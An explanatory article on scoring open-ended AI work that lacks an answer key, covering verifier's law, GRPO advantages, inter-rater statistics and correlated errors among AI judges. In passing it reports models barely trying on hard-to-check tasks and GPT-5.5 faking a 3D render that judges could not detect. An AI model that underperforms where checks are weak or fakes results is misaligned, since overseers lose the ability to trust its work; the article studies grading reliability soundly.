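# Grading open-ended AI work that has no answer key

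## What it means that work cannot be checked

Grading AI work means scoring something a model has produced, such as an answer, an essay, a program or a plan. Developers use these scores to train and compare language models and to decide what to release. Some scores are easy to trust because anyone can look up an independent answer. Advice, essays, research plans and most professional writing have no such answer, so graders have to use judgement. Schools and examination boards have had the same problem with essays for more than a century, and AI researchers now borrow much of their vocabulary.

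A user might ask a model for the sum of 4,817 and 2,596, or for a memo advising a hospital on how many nurses to put on its night shifts.

A grader, meaning any person or machine that assigns a score, needs only the number 7,413 to mark the sum, and can ignore the model's method and tone. That number is ground truth, which is an answer or outcome, independent of the grader, that can show a grade to be wrong. A short program can compare the model's answer with it any number of times. When developers train a model on a score computed this way, they call the score a verifiable reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

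A grader can check parts of the memo by adding up the hours in the proposed roster, looking for the staffing rule it cites, and noticing that sick leave is missing. A language model used as a grader, which the field calls a judge, can do all of this in seconds. But nobody can establish on the day of grading whether the advice is right, and even a year later the evidence would be thin. If the hospital followed the memo and its patients did well, they might have done just as well with two fewer nurses, and the hospital can't repeat the winter to find out. So the grade is an opinion, and for now other graders can dispute it only with opinions of their own.

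*Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises people who build tests for AI agents to choose tasks that a program can check while almost never passing a wrong solution or failing a right one, and to reject requests such as "make this game more fun". It also offers a rough test of whether a task is well specified. Two experts read the description and each write a checking program, and anything that passes one program should pass the other. The hospital memo fails this test because a director of nursing would check the number of patients per nurse, a finance director would check overtime, and a memo could easily pass one check and fail the other.

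Ground truth is often a judgement that somebody made earlier and wrote down. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), points out that a competition maths problem is trivial to mark with the answer key, and that good test cases do the same for code that would be tedious to read. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) measures this effect in exams. Given the official answer and marking scheme, small, cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for 0.2 percent of the variation in scores. Without the scheme, scores inflated and judges disagreed more, because "grading turns back into answering". That result is encouraging for exams, where an examiner has already settled what a good answer contains, but nobody has done so for the hospital.

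### Why the check is missing

Sometimes work can be checked, but checking it takes too much work. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei notes, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. This is the easiest case to address, since money and better software both help.

Sometimes the outcome comes too late. In another example from Wei, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to learn whether the diet does a population any good. A developer who is willing to wait can collect outcomes and review old grades, but such late outcomes are no help to a training run that needs thousands of scores an hour. By the time an outcome arrives, many other things have affected it too.

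Sometimes competent people disagree about what is good. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this a mathematical form. Let X be the request and Y the output that the requester is after. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is before anyone reads the request, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the request removes. The reliability ceiling of the task is then

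R = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

and no model can exceed it, however large, because a model sees only X. ("Reliability" here is a property of the task, and has nothing to do with agreement between graders.) Majumdar splits the shortfall, 1 − R, into two parts. One part would vanish if somebody supplied missing information, such as the hospital's admission records. The other depends on the reader and has no fixed value to discover. A task with neither part is fully verifiable, like arithmetic. A task with only missing information is "ideally verifiable", like a medical diagnosis that more tests would settle. Creative writing and open-ended advice have some of the reader-dependent part, and Majumdar classes them as unverifiable for good.

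This account is weakest in its treatment of variety. Two programs with different text can both be correct, so Majumdar counts programs that pass the same tests as one output. We have no test suite for deciding which poems are equivalent, so some of the apparent ceiling on poetry may only reflect that there are many good poems.

Sometimes work cannot be checked because the grader cannot follow it. There may be a definite answer, but the graders may be wrong about it in the same direction. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light travelled through. Most of them accepted it without supporting evidence, even though they were the best graders of physics available. The paper argues that human review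 will fail on the hardest research tasks for similar reasons.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note Charlie Griffin wrote for colleagues at the same institute, adds danger to the list. It describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is very informative, but they can die if it fails. Petri-dish experiments are safe but may not track what matters. A document on company culture is hard to judge by reading it, but its effects might eventually show up in profit, and a company can try several without much risk. Releasing a dangerous AI system to test the safety research behind it would be too risky.

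Most of these problems apply to the staffing memo. A proper trial across many wards would be expensive, the results would take a year or more, and the nurses' union and the finance office want different things from a roster. The hospital also will not deliberately understaff a ward, though it could learn a lot from doing so.

This also makes graders hard to test. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that to measure whether a form of assistance helps human graders, researchers would need real-world tasks that have ground truth but are too difficult for people to judge unaided. Difficult real-world tasks usually lack ground truth. Evidence about grading therefore comes disproportionately from work that someone could check, and it may not carry over to work that no one can check.

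### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's spectrum of tasks, which runs from crisp to fuzzy. Success on a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish fuzzy tasks by how well people judge the results. A fuzzy task is easy to supervise if human judgments are dependable, even though nobody can state the rule behind them, and hard to supervise if those judgments are systematically flawed.

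Image labeling shows why the two questions need separating. No one has a satisfactory written definition of what makes a patch of pixels a bus, so the task is fuzzy by their account. But people who look at the picture label it correctly, so the missing definition does little harm here.

The definition of a crisp task requires both agreement and verifiability, but a forecast can meet the first condition before it meets the second. Suppose a model predicts that the hospital's emergency admissions will rise by a tenth before next winter. The criterion is clear and experts will agree once the figures are in, but no one can mark the prediction right or wrong today. Probabilistic forecasts are even harder to check, because a forecast of 70 percent is not refuted when the event does not happen. Only a long run of forecasts shows whether events given 70 percent occur about seven times in ten.

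The sources seem to contradict each other about the poem, but both can be right. Bowkis and colleagues treat writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can supply a dependable training signal. Majumdar treats it as permanently unverifiable. Readers know whether a poem pleased them, so a developer who collects many of their verdicts can train a model to please readers. Those verdicts are a good measure of taste, but they measure quality only if readers' approval is the standard. Many people would accept that standard for a poem, but it is plainly the wrong one for a hospital staffing memo, even if managers enjoy reading it.

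Research conclusions are fuzzy and usually hard to supervise, but how hard depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates empirical work, which humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating, from conceptual work, where evaluators must rely on "just thinking about it". His examples of conceptual work are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where the record of consensus is much weaker. If a trial compares two drugs, the claim that one lowers blood pressure more than the other is empirical, while a claim about what the trial implies for health policy is partly conceptual.

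Most real work combines parts that can be checked with parts that cannot. Bowkis and colleagues observe that an agent probing another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read the results, even though its task seems clear-cut. The hospital memo makes a recommendation that depends on judgement, but it also contains a good deal of arithmetic. A grader can check the arithmetic, but it would be a mistake to treat a high mark for it as a mark for the advice.

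### Verifier's law

Wei connects all of this to training. What Wei calls verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here breaks down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
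3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

An AI judge that grades hospital memos meets three of the five conditions. It takes seconds, a thousand copies can run at once, and it can rank twenty memos from best to worst. But there is still no objective truth to compare its grades against, and without that nobody knows how noisy they are. A developer can therefore have the practical conveniences of a verifiable task without the conditions that made the score worth raising.

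Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and AI has so far solved most of them. Wei also remarks that a benchmark failing those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the inference, because if hard-to-verify tasks rarely become benchmarks, the record shows little about how fast models improve on them. "Proportional" is also a strong word for a relationship that nobody has measured. Still, what people report from daily use fits Wei's claim. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt finds that models "seem to barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. That is one experienced user's impression, and Greenblatt suspects several causes.

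How verifiable a task looks can also change as models improve. For *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post from August 2026, a researcher asked 12 models spanning three years to reproduce an experiment from a paper on AI debate, and scored each attempt against 14 written requirements. The earliest attempts were so far off that a check could have found almost no difference between them. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements distinguished better attempts from worse ones. Pass-or-fail grading would have shown almost no progress until GPT-5, although the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The task was mostly code and had a correct version to aim at, so it is less clear that a task like writing a poem would also become easier to grade as attempts improved.

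### How a grade becomes a training signal

The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reward is the score a response receives. The advantage is how much better a response scored than some baseline. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The baseline used to come from a second model, which developers trained to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that model. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the policy write several answers to the same question and compares the answers with one another. They used 64 answers per question. For answer i with reward r_i,

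advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the policy writes four memos for the hospital and a judge scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the scores differ from it by −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3. The squares of these differences average 0.045, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.21. (This divides by the size of the group, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less would give 0.24.) Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then moves the policy towards the wording of the fourth memo and away from that of the first, with limits that keep each step small. The two middle memos contribute nothing to the update.

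If a generous judge adds 0.1 to every score, the advantages do not change. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall size of the differences. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 also produce −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a tiny difference between memos, which may be no more than the judge's inconsistency, affects the policy as much as a large difference in quality. With right-or-wrong rewards, the same division gives more weight to groups in which most answers are right or most are wrong, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer in a group that is half right gets 1.

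An error in one answer's score also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group. Suppose the judge overrates the third memo by 0.3, so that the scores become 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The advantages are then −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. Training now discourages the second memo, although its score did not change, and the best memo's advantage falls by about a third. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that, in general, the gap GRPO uses between an answer's score and the group average is the true gap plus the judge's error on that answer, minus the group's average error, and that larger errors push answers in the wrong direction more often.

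Honest disagreement can harm training as much as a careless judge can. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied models that learn to recommend films from Reddit threads, where about five people on average had answered each request. The existing method scored a list of films against one respondent's suggestions at a time, treating that person's taste as the answer key. No respondent had made a mistake, but the choice of respondent accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages, so little of it reflected the quality of the list. When the researchers gave credit for any film that any respondent had named, training matched the old method's result in between a quarter and about half as many steps.

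### Reliability, validity and the uses of a grade

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same with another grader, on another occasion or under different wording of the instructions. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, as with a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high.

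Several judges can agree and still be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that tried to count the false statements AI agents made. The judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when the agent was reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges, scored in the same way, reproduced the wrong count. Adding more judges would have made the researchers more confident in that count without correcting it.

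How much a judge's error matters depends on what the grade is for. In training with GRPO, an error that adds the same amount to every score is harmless, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. Errors that vary with the answer do affect training. For example, a judge that overrates long memos will teach the policy to write long memos. Accuracy alone is also not enough. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge gives tied scores within a group separately from how often its verdicts are correct. If a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, GRPO has no score differences to learn from.

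A grade can also help people decide whether to release a model or trust it with a kind of work. A consistent bias in the grades matters a great deal for these decisions, because people compare the figure with a threshold. Random error matters less, since averaging over thousands of outputs removes most of it, but it does not remove errors that the grades share. Bowkis and colleagues consider a decision of this sort, which depends on an overall estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden goal. Ten research papers may all support a reassuring estimate while resting on the same mistaken assumption.

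A judge whose scores are right on average across a thousand memos may still be badly wrong about a single one, such as the memo that the hospital is about to act on. The reviewer of that memo can leave it ungraded and ask for the admission records, which a training run cannot do.

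## Measuring whether graders agree

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two high-school English papers to 200 teachers for marking and analysed 142 replies. The marks spanned 37 points for one paper and 44 for the other, according to *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011). The pupil's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it. Differences in pass marks explain little of this, because the median marks from schools with a pass mark of 70 and schools with a pass mark of 75 barely differed.

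Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise in 1913 with exams in mathematics and history. According to *What We Know About Grading*, teachers disagreed more about the mathematics exam than about the English papers, and even more about one of the history exams. Teachers who agree on the right answer to a mathematics problem can still disagree about how much credit to give a partly correct one.

Training did not obviously help graders agree. Brimi gave one essay to English teachers in a single school district who had all spent about 18 hours learning the same marking scheme. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it scores from 50 to 96, including ten As and six Fs. However, each teacher had set their own weights for the scheme's seven traits, and because the essay argued against abortion, some may have been marking the opinion.

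A range is a crude measure because two unusual marks can determine it, and it tends to grow as more teachers take part. The standard deviation of Brimi's marks, 9.6 points, is a fairer summary. But marks for a single essay can't show whether the teachers would put ten essays in the same order. Researchers need many graders and many essays to measure that.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability, on a scale of nine grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers gave them no common standard because they wanted to see the differences of opinion in "uncontrolled grading".

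Of the 300 papers, 94 percent received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between pairs of readers was .31.

Some of that spread comes from having so many readers. If the grades have a standard deviation of two points and readers correlate at .31, 53 readers will typically give one paper grades that span seven or eight points. Even if they correlated at .70, the grades would still span about five. The correlation is therefore the more informative figure, and it is low, since roughly 30 percent of the variation in one reader's grades reflects something another reader also responded to.

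Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for patterns in the disagreement. The method starts from the correlation between every pair of readers and finds groups whose grades rise and fall together. The readers shared a substantial core of agreement about which papers were better, but they also fell into five groups, or "schools of thought", which differed in what they rewarded most: ideas, form (meaning organisation), flavor (style and personality), mechanics such as spelling, or wording. A reader's profession was a poor predictor of their taste. Lawyers, for instance, agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with other lawyers.

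Graders can disagree consistently because they value different things. If a paper has a fresh argument and terrible spelling, a grader who cares most about ideas might give it an 8, while one who cares most about mechanics might give it a 3. Each would probably give a similar score next week. Adding graders helps random errors cancel out, but it won't bring these two scores closer together. The average depends on the panel's mix of graders, so whoever chooses the panel partly decides the grade.

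In an earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed 20 readers and 38 essays and found three weak groups of this kind, which they warned might be due to chance. The correlation between two unrelated readers typically differs from zero by about .16 with 38 essays, but by only about .06 with 300 papers, so the five schools are less likely to be due to chance.

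They still explain only part of the disagreement, because more than half of the variability in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. Correlations between readers can't separate these two causes, since consistent personal preferences and carelessness both lower the correlation. To tell them apart, the same readers would have to grade the same papers again.

### What each statistic measures

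Percent agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same score. It is easy to understand, but two graders who barely read the work will agree often if both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the observed share of items on which the graders agree. Pe is the share expected if each grader kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce.

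Kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, gives credit for near misses. On a scale with n categories, a pair of scores i and j earns the weight

w_ij = 1 − ((i − j) / (n − 1))²,

and the weighted agreements take the place of Po and Pe in the formula for kappa. The result simplifies to

QWK = 1 − (mean squared gap between the graders' scores) / (mean squared gap if the scores were paired at random).

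Both kappas compare two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of graders, with missing scores, and with categories, ranks or numbers. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work. One version of the ICC counts a constant difference in severity between graders as error, and another ignores it. Rank correlation uses only the order in which each grader ranks the pieces.

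Suppose two graders score four of the hospital staffing memos. One gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other gives 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do the scores match exactly? | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do exact matches exceed chance? | −.23 |
| QWK | How far does agreement exceed chance if near misses earn credit? | .71 |
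| Krippendorff's alpha | How much less do any number of graders disagree than chance would have them do? | .71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | How much of the variation comes from the work, if severity counts as error? | .77 |
| ICC, consistency | How much comes from the work, if severity is ignored? | 1 |
| Rank correlation | Do the graders put the work in the same order? | 1 |

All of these values are correct, but they suit different uses. GRPO ignores a constant difference in scores, so a developer training with it can measure consistency. A hospital that acts only on memos scoring 4 or more needs absolute agreement, because it would act on two memos if it used one grader's scores and only one memo if it used the other's.

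The ICC also depends on how much the work varies in quality. If quality has a variance of 4 and grading error a variance of 1, the ICC is 4/5, or .80. If the same grader scores a batch of similar answers, where quality has a variance of only 0.25, the ICC drops to .20, even though the error variance is still 1. This matters for training because a GRPO group consists of one model's answers to one request. A judge's reliability on a benchmark that mixes strong and weak models may be a poor guide to its reliability within such a group.

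Averaging scores before calculating agreement can hide the same problem. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) usefully separates whether a judge ranks responses as clinicians do, whether it uses the scale as they do, and whether it is more lenient. But the calculation first averages each model's scores over all conversations. A high ICC on those averages would support using the judge to compare models, but would be much weaker evidence that the judge can grade a single reply to a distressed person.

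### When the same agreement gives different numbers

Suppose two graders each pass or fail 100 memos and agree on 90. They both pass 45, both fail 45, and disagree on the other ten, with each grader passing five that the other fails. Each grader passes half the memos, so chance agreement is .5 × .5 + .5 × .5 = .50, and kappa is (.90 − .50) / .50 = .80.

Now suppose both graders pass 85 memos, both fail 5, and they again disagree on ten. Each grader passes 90 memos. Chance agreement is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82, and kappa is (.90 − .82) / .18 = .44. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, call this the kappa paradox. They also construct a case in which two graders give the same score to more than 99 percent of 1,000 essays but have a QWK of only .49.

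In the lopsided case, 15 memos got a fail from at least one grader, but only five got a fail from both. If the point of grading is to catch the rare bad memo, these graders are not doing well, and the 90 percent agreement hides it. If bad memos are rare and harmless, the low kappa is needlessly alarming. Readers need the full table of verdicts, rather than a single coefficient, to see which situation applies.

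QWK is also sensitive to the scale. In another example from Doewes and colleagues, one grader scores three essays 1, 2, 3 and the other scores them 2, 1, 3. The squared gaps are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2/3. Pairing the scores at random gives a mean of 4/3, so QWK is 1 − (2/3)/(4/3) = .50. If both graders give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, the gaps between their scores don't change. But random pairings now produce larger gaps, raising their mean square to 28/9 and QWK to .79. A widely used labeling scheme would call the first result "moderate" agreement and the second "substantial."

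Changing the scoring scale can raise quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Doewes and colleagues trained essay-scoring models on a public set of essays, each scored by two people. When they added the two human scores together instead of taking the higher one, QWK rose on all six essay questions. On one question it rose from .68 to .70, the usual pass mark for such models. Unweighted kappa fell on all six, because exact matches are harder on a longer scale. Kappa with linear weights, which penalise a gap in proportion to its size, changed least.

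### How well experts agree about AI work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of AI models with that of human professionals in 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation judged the work unlabelled, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. OpenAI, which ran the study, also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. Experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time, and the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7 percent of the time.

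These percentages count a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. A verdict scores 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is the average of 1 − |H1 − H2|, where H1 and H2 are the two verdicts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50 percent.

The agreement figures are also not corrected for chance. If experts never called a tie and chose each side equally often, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the kappa formula would give .42 for the experts and .31 for the automated grader. If they used the three verdicts equally often, chance agreement would be 56 percent, and the figures would be .34 and .23. The real mix of verdicts may differ from both assumptions, but under either one the automated grader has only two-thirds to three-quarters of the experts' agreement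 beyond chance, a larger shortfall than the raw gap of five percentage points suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues considered the usual coefficients less applicable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered scores.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and usually lost the comparison. As models improve, the comparisons get closer, so experts are likely to agree less even if the experts themselves don't change.

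In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report much higher agreement, 94.4 percent, among evaluators judging whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work on real freelance projects. But the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 3 percent of projects at random would agree 94.2 percent of the time. The 94.4 percent is therefore almost no evidence of the evaluators' skill. They were probably not careless, though, since many failures were blatant, such as an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

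Their comparisons between two AI agents are more informative. Evaluators could prefer either agent or call them equal, and they agreed 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance (a kappa of about .36). They preferred opposite agents only 5.9 percent of the time. In most disagreements, one evaluator preferred an agent and the other called the two equal.

Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often on whether to accept AI work as the work became more complex. Lower agreement could still be better evidence of the evaluators' skill if agents succeeded more often, because less agreement would be expected by chance. With a success rate of 40 percent, for example, chance agreement would be only about 52 percent.

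In mental health, experts have agreed much less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented users in distress. The psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric and practised together for 90 minutes first. The ICC for a single rater ranged from .087 to .295 across the factors, and values below .40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong grade could do the most damage, than about replies on attention disorders.

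Graders agreed least on whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 and explained in an interview that a reply earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Krippendorff's alpha on this factor was −.203. Much of this comes from one rater's average being 1.7 points above the other's, because alpha counts even a constant gap as disagreement. The negative value therefore does not necessarily mean that the raters ranked the replies in opposite orders.

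Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had three coherent clinical philosophies, centred on safety, on keeping the person engaged, and on cultural context. These resemble the schools of thought among essay readers, but only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so we can't tell whether it reflects a school or a personal habit. They also argue that better measurement would not resolve the disagreement. That seems too strong for the factor about AI limits, because adding a sentence to the rubric on whether a reminder is required would probably raise agreement. But whoever wrote that sentence would be settling the clinical dispute, and higher agreement would not show that they had settled it correctly.

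Graders agree more easily on other aspects of the same kind of work. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their kappa was .80 for how much a reply soothed the user, .69 for how much it reframed the problem, and .40 for how much it endorsed the user's view. These are rough estimates because there were only 60 replies, and the confidence interval for the .40 runs from .04 to .64.

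The AI judges in that study had kappas of .63 to .72 with the average of the two experts. *What Users Cannot See* warns against concluding from this that the judges beat the experts' .40 on endorsement, because averaging removes some of each expert's peculiarities and gives the judge a steadier target. For example, if two experts' scores correlate at .40, a third expert who correlates at .40 with each of them will correlate at .48 with their average, despite being no better than they are. A fair comparison would measure the judge against one expert at a time, or measure a third expert against the same average.

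### What high agreement can hide

All these statistics compare graders with one another, so a mistake or shortcut that every grader shares counts as agreement. Brimi describes a study by Kahn (2000) of 15 high-school English teachers who shared a rubric and regularly swapped papers to show that their grading was reliable and unbiased. Kahn found that the rubric mainly rewarded a rigid five-paragraph form and gave less attention to the quality of the ideas and the support for them. Teachers can agree more easily on whether an essay has five paragraphs than on whether its argument is good, so a school that picks its criteria for high agreement will tend to grade form rather than argument.

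Something similar could have happened in Brimi's study. Several teachers took marks off because the essay's thesis came late. The state's writing test discourages this, but Brimi considers it sound strategy on a controversial subject. If the district had trained all 73 teachers to deduct the same number of marks for a late thesis, their scores might well have been closer together but would have been worse by Brimi's standard.

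AI judges can share a blind spot with the model they grade. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D render that GPT-5.5 had faked. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, and a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. Ten such judges could look at the picture, pass it, and agree perfectly. Adding a person who opened the file and rejected the render would then lower the panel's measured reliability.

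## Noise, severity, halo and drift in grades

The median correlation of .31 between Diederich's readers is too low for anyone to rely on a single reader's grade. The obvious remedy is to average several grades, and a simple model predicts how much that helps. It treats a grade X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E.

The true score is the average grade that a piece of work would get from an endless supply of similar graders. It need not equal the work's quality, since all those graders might overrate long essays. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

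ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

If two graders' errors are independent and equally large, their grades correlate at exactly ρ. Averaging k such graders leaves Var(T) unchanged and divides Var(E) by k, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If one reader's grades have a reliability of .31, averaging the grades of two readers raises it to .47, five to .69, nine to .80 and twenty to .90. Few schools could afford nine readers per essay, but a developer can easily pay for nine AI judges, so it matters whether the judges' errors are independent.

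### Graders who make the same mistakes

If the errors of every pair of graders correlate at r, the average of k grades has (1 + (k − 1)r) / k times the error variance of a single grade. For nine graders, that is 11 percent if their errors are independent and 56 percent if they correlate at .5. At that correlation, even a thousand graders could not bring it below 50 percent. Dividing k by 1 + (k − 1)r gives the number of independent graders who would do equally well, which is 1.8 for nine graders whose errors correlate at .5.

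The Spearman–Brown formula cannot detect a mistake that all graders share, because a shared mistake also makes their grades correlate. Suppose quality, a shared mistake and each grader's own error each account for a third of the variance in grades. Any two graders then correlate at .67, and the formula predicts a reliability of .95 for the average of nine graders. That prediction is correct for the true score, which includes the shared mistake, but quality accounts for only 47 percent of the variance in the average.

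AI judges share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from a hundred people counted as the right answer for each item. The judges' errors correlated at .39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time and the nine's majority vote 72.0 percent, while a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors was right about 94 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap. A third of the items came from those the human labellers disagreed on most, so some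 of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings.

More capable judges can have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that three frontier models from different companies chose the better of two responses with 91 to 93 percent accuracy, but their errors correlated at .56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges had errors that correlated at .21 and were equivalent to 3.5. Adding five weak judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models alone (91.5 percent against 93.3). The effective number measures how much averaging helps but reveals little about how accurate the individual judges are.

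Shared errors can also mislead researchers who treat every vote as a separate observation. If ten judges with shared errors vote on 100 pairs of responses, their 1,000 votes provide less evidence than 1,000 independent observations would. On one category of pairs, Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference in 28 percent of samples where a test that counted each pair once did not.

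### The limit set by an unreliable reference

Researchers usually test a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. If the errors on the two sides are independent,

observed correlation = correlation of the true scores × √(judge's reliability × human reliability).

A perfect judge, with a reliability of 1 and the right true scores, could therefore correlate with the humans at no more than the square root of their reliability. That limit is √.31, or .56, for one of Diederich's readers and about .90 for the average of nine. An excellent judge could correlate at only .50 with a single reader, but .50 would be a poor result against the nine-reader average.

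If the grades of two equally reliable humans correlate at ρ, a perfect judge's grades can correlate with either human's at √ρ, which is higher. So a judge that agrees with one person better than a second person does may just be less noisy than the second person. The judge's correlation can exceed √ρ if it makes the same mistakes as the human. If both overrate long essays, the correlation rises without the judge recognising quality any better.

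### Separating the sources of variation

The true-score model puts everything that varies apart from the true score into one error term. Generalizability theory splits that term up. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, writes a judge's score as a sum of separate effects:

score = mean + work + prompt + model + (work × prompt) + (work × model) + (prompt × model) + (work × prompt × model) + run.

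The model effect is severity. A work × model effect is present when, after allowing for severity, one judge scores the first hospital memo higher and another scores the second higher. The run term covers variation in scores when the same model gets the same prompt again. A researcher who collects scores for every combination can estimate the variance of each term, then predict the reliability of other designs. As in the two versions of the intraclass correlation, severity counts as error for absolute scores but not for ranking.

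In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. The variance in the total scores divided as follows.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Essay topics | 3.5% |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls | 7.8% |

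These figures imply that one call to one judge has a reliability of .72 for ranking essays on the same topic and .59 for absolute scores. Three calls to the same judge raise these reliabilities to .77 and .62, while one call to each of three judges raises them to .88 and .81. Repeated calls to one judge average out only the error in the last row of the table, so even unlimited calls would not raise the reliability for ranking above .80.

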